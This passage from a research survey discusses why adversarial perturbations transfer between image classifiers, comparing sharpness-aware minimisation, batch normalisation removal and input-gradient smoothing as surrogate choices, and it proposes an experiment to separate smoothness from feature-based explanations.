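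Better generalisation to clean images does not explain SAM's gain. For a ResNet-18 on ImageNet, the large neighbourhood reduced clean accuracy from the standard 69.8% to 67.9%, while the usual setting of $\rho = 0.05$ raised it to 70.3% but transferred less well. Stronger weight decay made transfer worse, so not every form of regularisation helps.

Partly trained networks remain useful surrogates in recent work. *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability with Checkpoints of a Single Model's Training* (2025) attacks selected checkpoints from one training run and reports better transfer than from ordinary ensembles. It attributes the improvement to checkpoints that have overfitted less. Either side of the dispute could accept that explanation, because an overfitted network may have both a sharper minimum and more features that other networks don't share.

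### Batch normalisation

Removing batch normalisation also improves a surrogate. Batch normalisation is a common component that rescales a network's activations using their mean and variance over a batch of images, which speeds up training. Benz and colleagues attacked ImageNet networks using ResNet-50 surrogates with and without it. In a basic iterative attack, removing it raised average success on the five targets with other architectures from 69.1% to 88.7%, and success on Inception-V3, the hardest of the five, from 34.2% to 72.1%. The surrogate without batch normalisation was less accurate on clean images (71.6% versus 76.5%) but kept more of its accuracy under small direct attacks.

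Benz and colleagues conclude that batch normalisation makes a network rely more on non-robust features. When trained on images in which only non-robust features predicted the label, a ResNet-18 without batch normalisation stayed at 10% accuracy, the level expected from guessing. On images whose robust and non-robust features indicated different labels, a network without it classified by the robust features throughout training.

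To measure reliance on robust features separately from accuracy, they compared the loss gradient at an image with the gradient at a copy containing slight random noise $u$:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\cos\big(\nabla_x L(x,y),\; \nabla_x L(x+u,y)\big)\right].$$

This value fell during standard training and was lower with batch normalisation. But it measures how little the gradient changes as the input changes, so it supports an explanation based on smoothness just as well as one based on features. The experiments on special datasets are better evidence about features. Networks trained on images with mainly robust features had values above 0.9, while those trained on non-robust features ended with very low values. The features available in the training data can apparently determine much of a network's smoothness.

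### Whether smoothing changes the features

Smoothing may in turn affect which features a network learns. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization Alone can Improve Adversarial Robustness* (2023) reports that SAM makes networks more robust without lowering clean accuracy. It argues, using a simplified model of the data, that SAM puts more weight on robust features, as adversarial training does. *On the Duality Between Sharpness-Aware Minimization and Adversarial Training* (2024) makes the same argument. This argument conflicts with the single-layer calculation above, which ignores how features compete during training. SAM still produces much less robust networks than adversarial training, so any shift in features is probably smaller too.

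Evidence about input-based smoothing predates the transfer sweeps. In *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* (2017), people who judged adversarial digits made on different networks were most likely to see the target digit when the perturbation came from a network with input-gradient regularisation. *Training Machine Learning Models by Regularizing their Explanations* (2018) adds that perturbations from such networks were better at fooling all the models tested, but cautions that firm conclusions would need a larger and more rigorous study with people. Even so, smoothing made perturbations more recognisable and more transferable, which suggests that it changed the features.

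Zhang and colleagues attacked VGG16 targets that they had adversarially trained on CIFAR-10 at two small radii. The table gives the targeted success rates.

| Surrogate | Target of radius 0.01 | Target of radius 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 20.2% | 4.8% |
| Adversarially trained like the target | 43.0% | 35.5% |
| SAM with Jacobian regularisation | 58.8% | 15.1% |

SAM with Jacobian regularisation was the better surrogate at radius 0.01, but at 0.05 it succeeded less than half as often as the adversarially trained surrogate. Its success rate was still three times the standard surrogate's, so it may have moved partway towards the features the more robust target uses. Zhang and colleagues report that SAM combined with one of the two input-based penalties was best against every target. The combination with input-gradient regularisation must therefore have had a success rate above 35.5%,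 as expected if that penalty does nearly the same thing as slight adversarial training.

### Flatness around the finished perturbation

Most of the 2025 work on flat minima looks for flatness around the perturbed image rather than in the surrogate's weights. *Beyond Deceptive Flatness* (2025) compares computing a perturbation to training a model, and trying the perturbation on unseen targets to testing the model. By this analogy, an attack should look for a perturbed image around which the surrogate's loss changes little, just as SAM looks for weights with that property. Zheng and colleagues take the same approach with several surrogates. They note that standard generalisation theory assumes that training and test cases come from the same distribution, which fails when the surrogate is a ResNet-50 and the target is a transformer. Their theory therefore requires surrogates with varied weaknesses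 as well as flatness. In their experiments, both flatness and variety improved transfer.

These attacks don't change the surrogate's weights, so their gains cannot come from the surrogate losing features. In Gubri and colleagues' ImageNet experiments at 4/255, RAP, an earlier attack of this kind, raised a standard ResNet-50's average success from 17.8% to 26.2%, while replacing the surrogate with a SAM-trained one raised it to 48.8%. By this rough comparison, flatness around the perturbed image provided about a quarter of the gain from SAM, though better attacks might provide more.

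Randomly resizing the image during the attack did much better than RAP, reaching 47.0% with the standard surrogate, and it reached 72.5% with the SAM surrogate. Jiang and Chen, by contrast, found that random rescaling made attacks from adversarially trained surrogates less successful. If rescaling works by averaging out noise in the gradient, then SAM surrogates still have plenty of that noise, and their advantage may come from something other than reducing it. However, the two studies used different attack budgets, so the contrast needs to be tested in a single experiment.

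### An experiment to separate the two accounts

A decisive experiment would change smoothness while keeping the features fixed, and then do the reverse. For the first part, researchers could take a standard surrogate and average its gradient over copies of the image with slight random noise. Averaging flattens sharp bends in the loss but leaves the gradient of a linear feature unchanged, even a brittle one. They would set the noise level so that the averaged loss is as smooth, relative to the length of its gradient, as the loss of a slightly robust surrogate. If attacks from the two surrogates then transferred equally well, smoothness would be enough to explain the gain.

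For the reverse, they would train some surrogates with adversarial training, some with SAM and others with Jacobian regularisation, then select networks with the same smoothness and clean accuracy. They would then repeat the permuted-label experiment of Ilyas and colleagues with each surrogate to see how their features differ. If features matter, surrogates of equal smoothness should differ in transfer, and the differences should correspond to what new networks learn from their perturbations. The differences should be largest on strongly robust targets.

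The weakness in the first part is that averaging over noise would remove a brittle feature that responds sharply within a very short distance, because such a feature is itself a bend in the loss. Researchers would need to repeat the test at several noise levels and use the same relabelling method to check which features the averaged gradient still changes.
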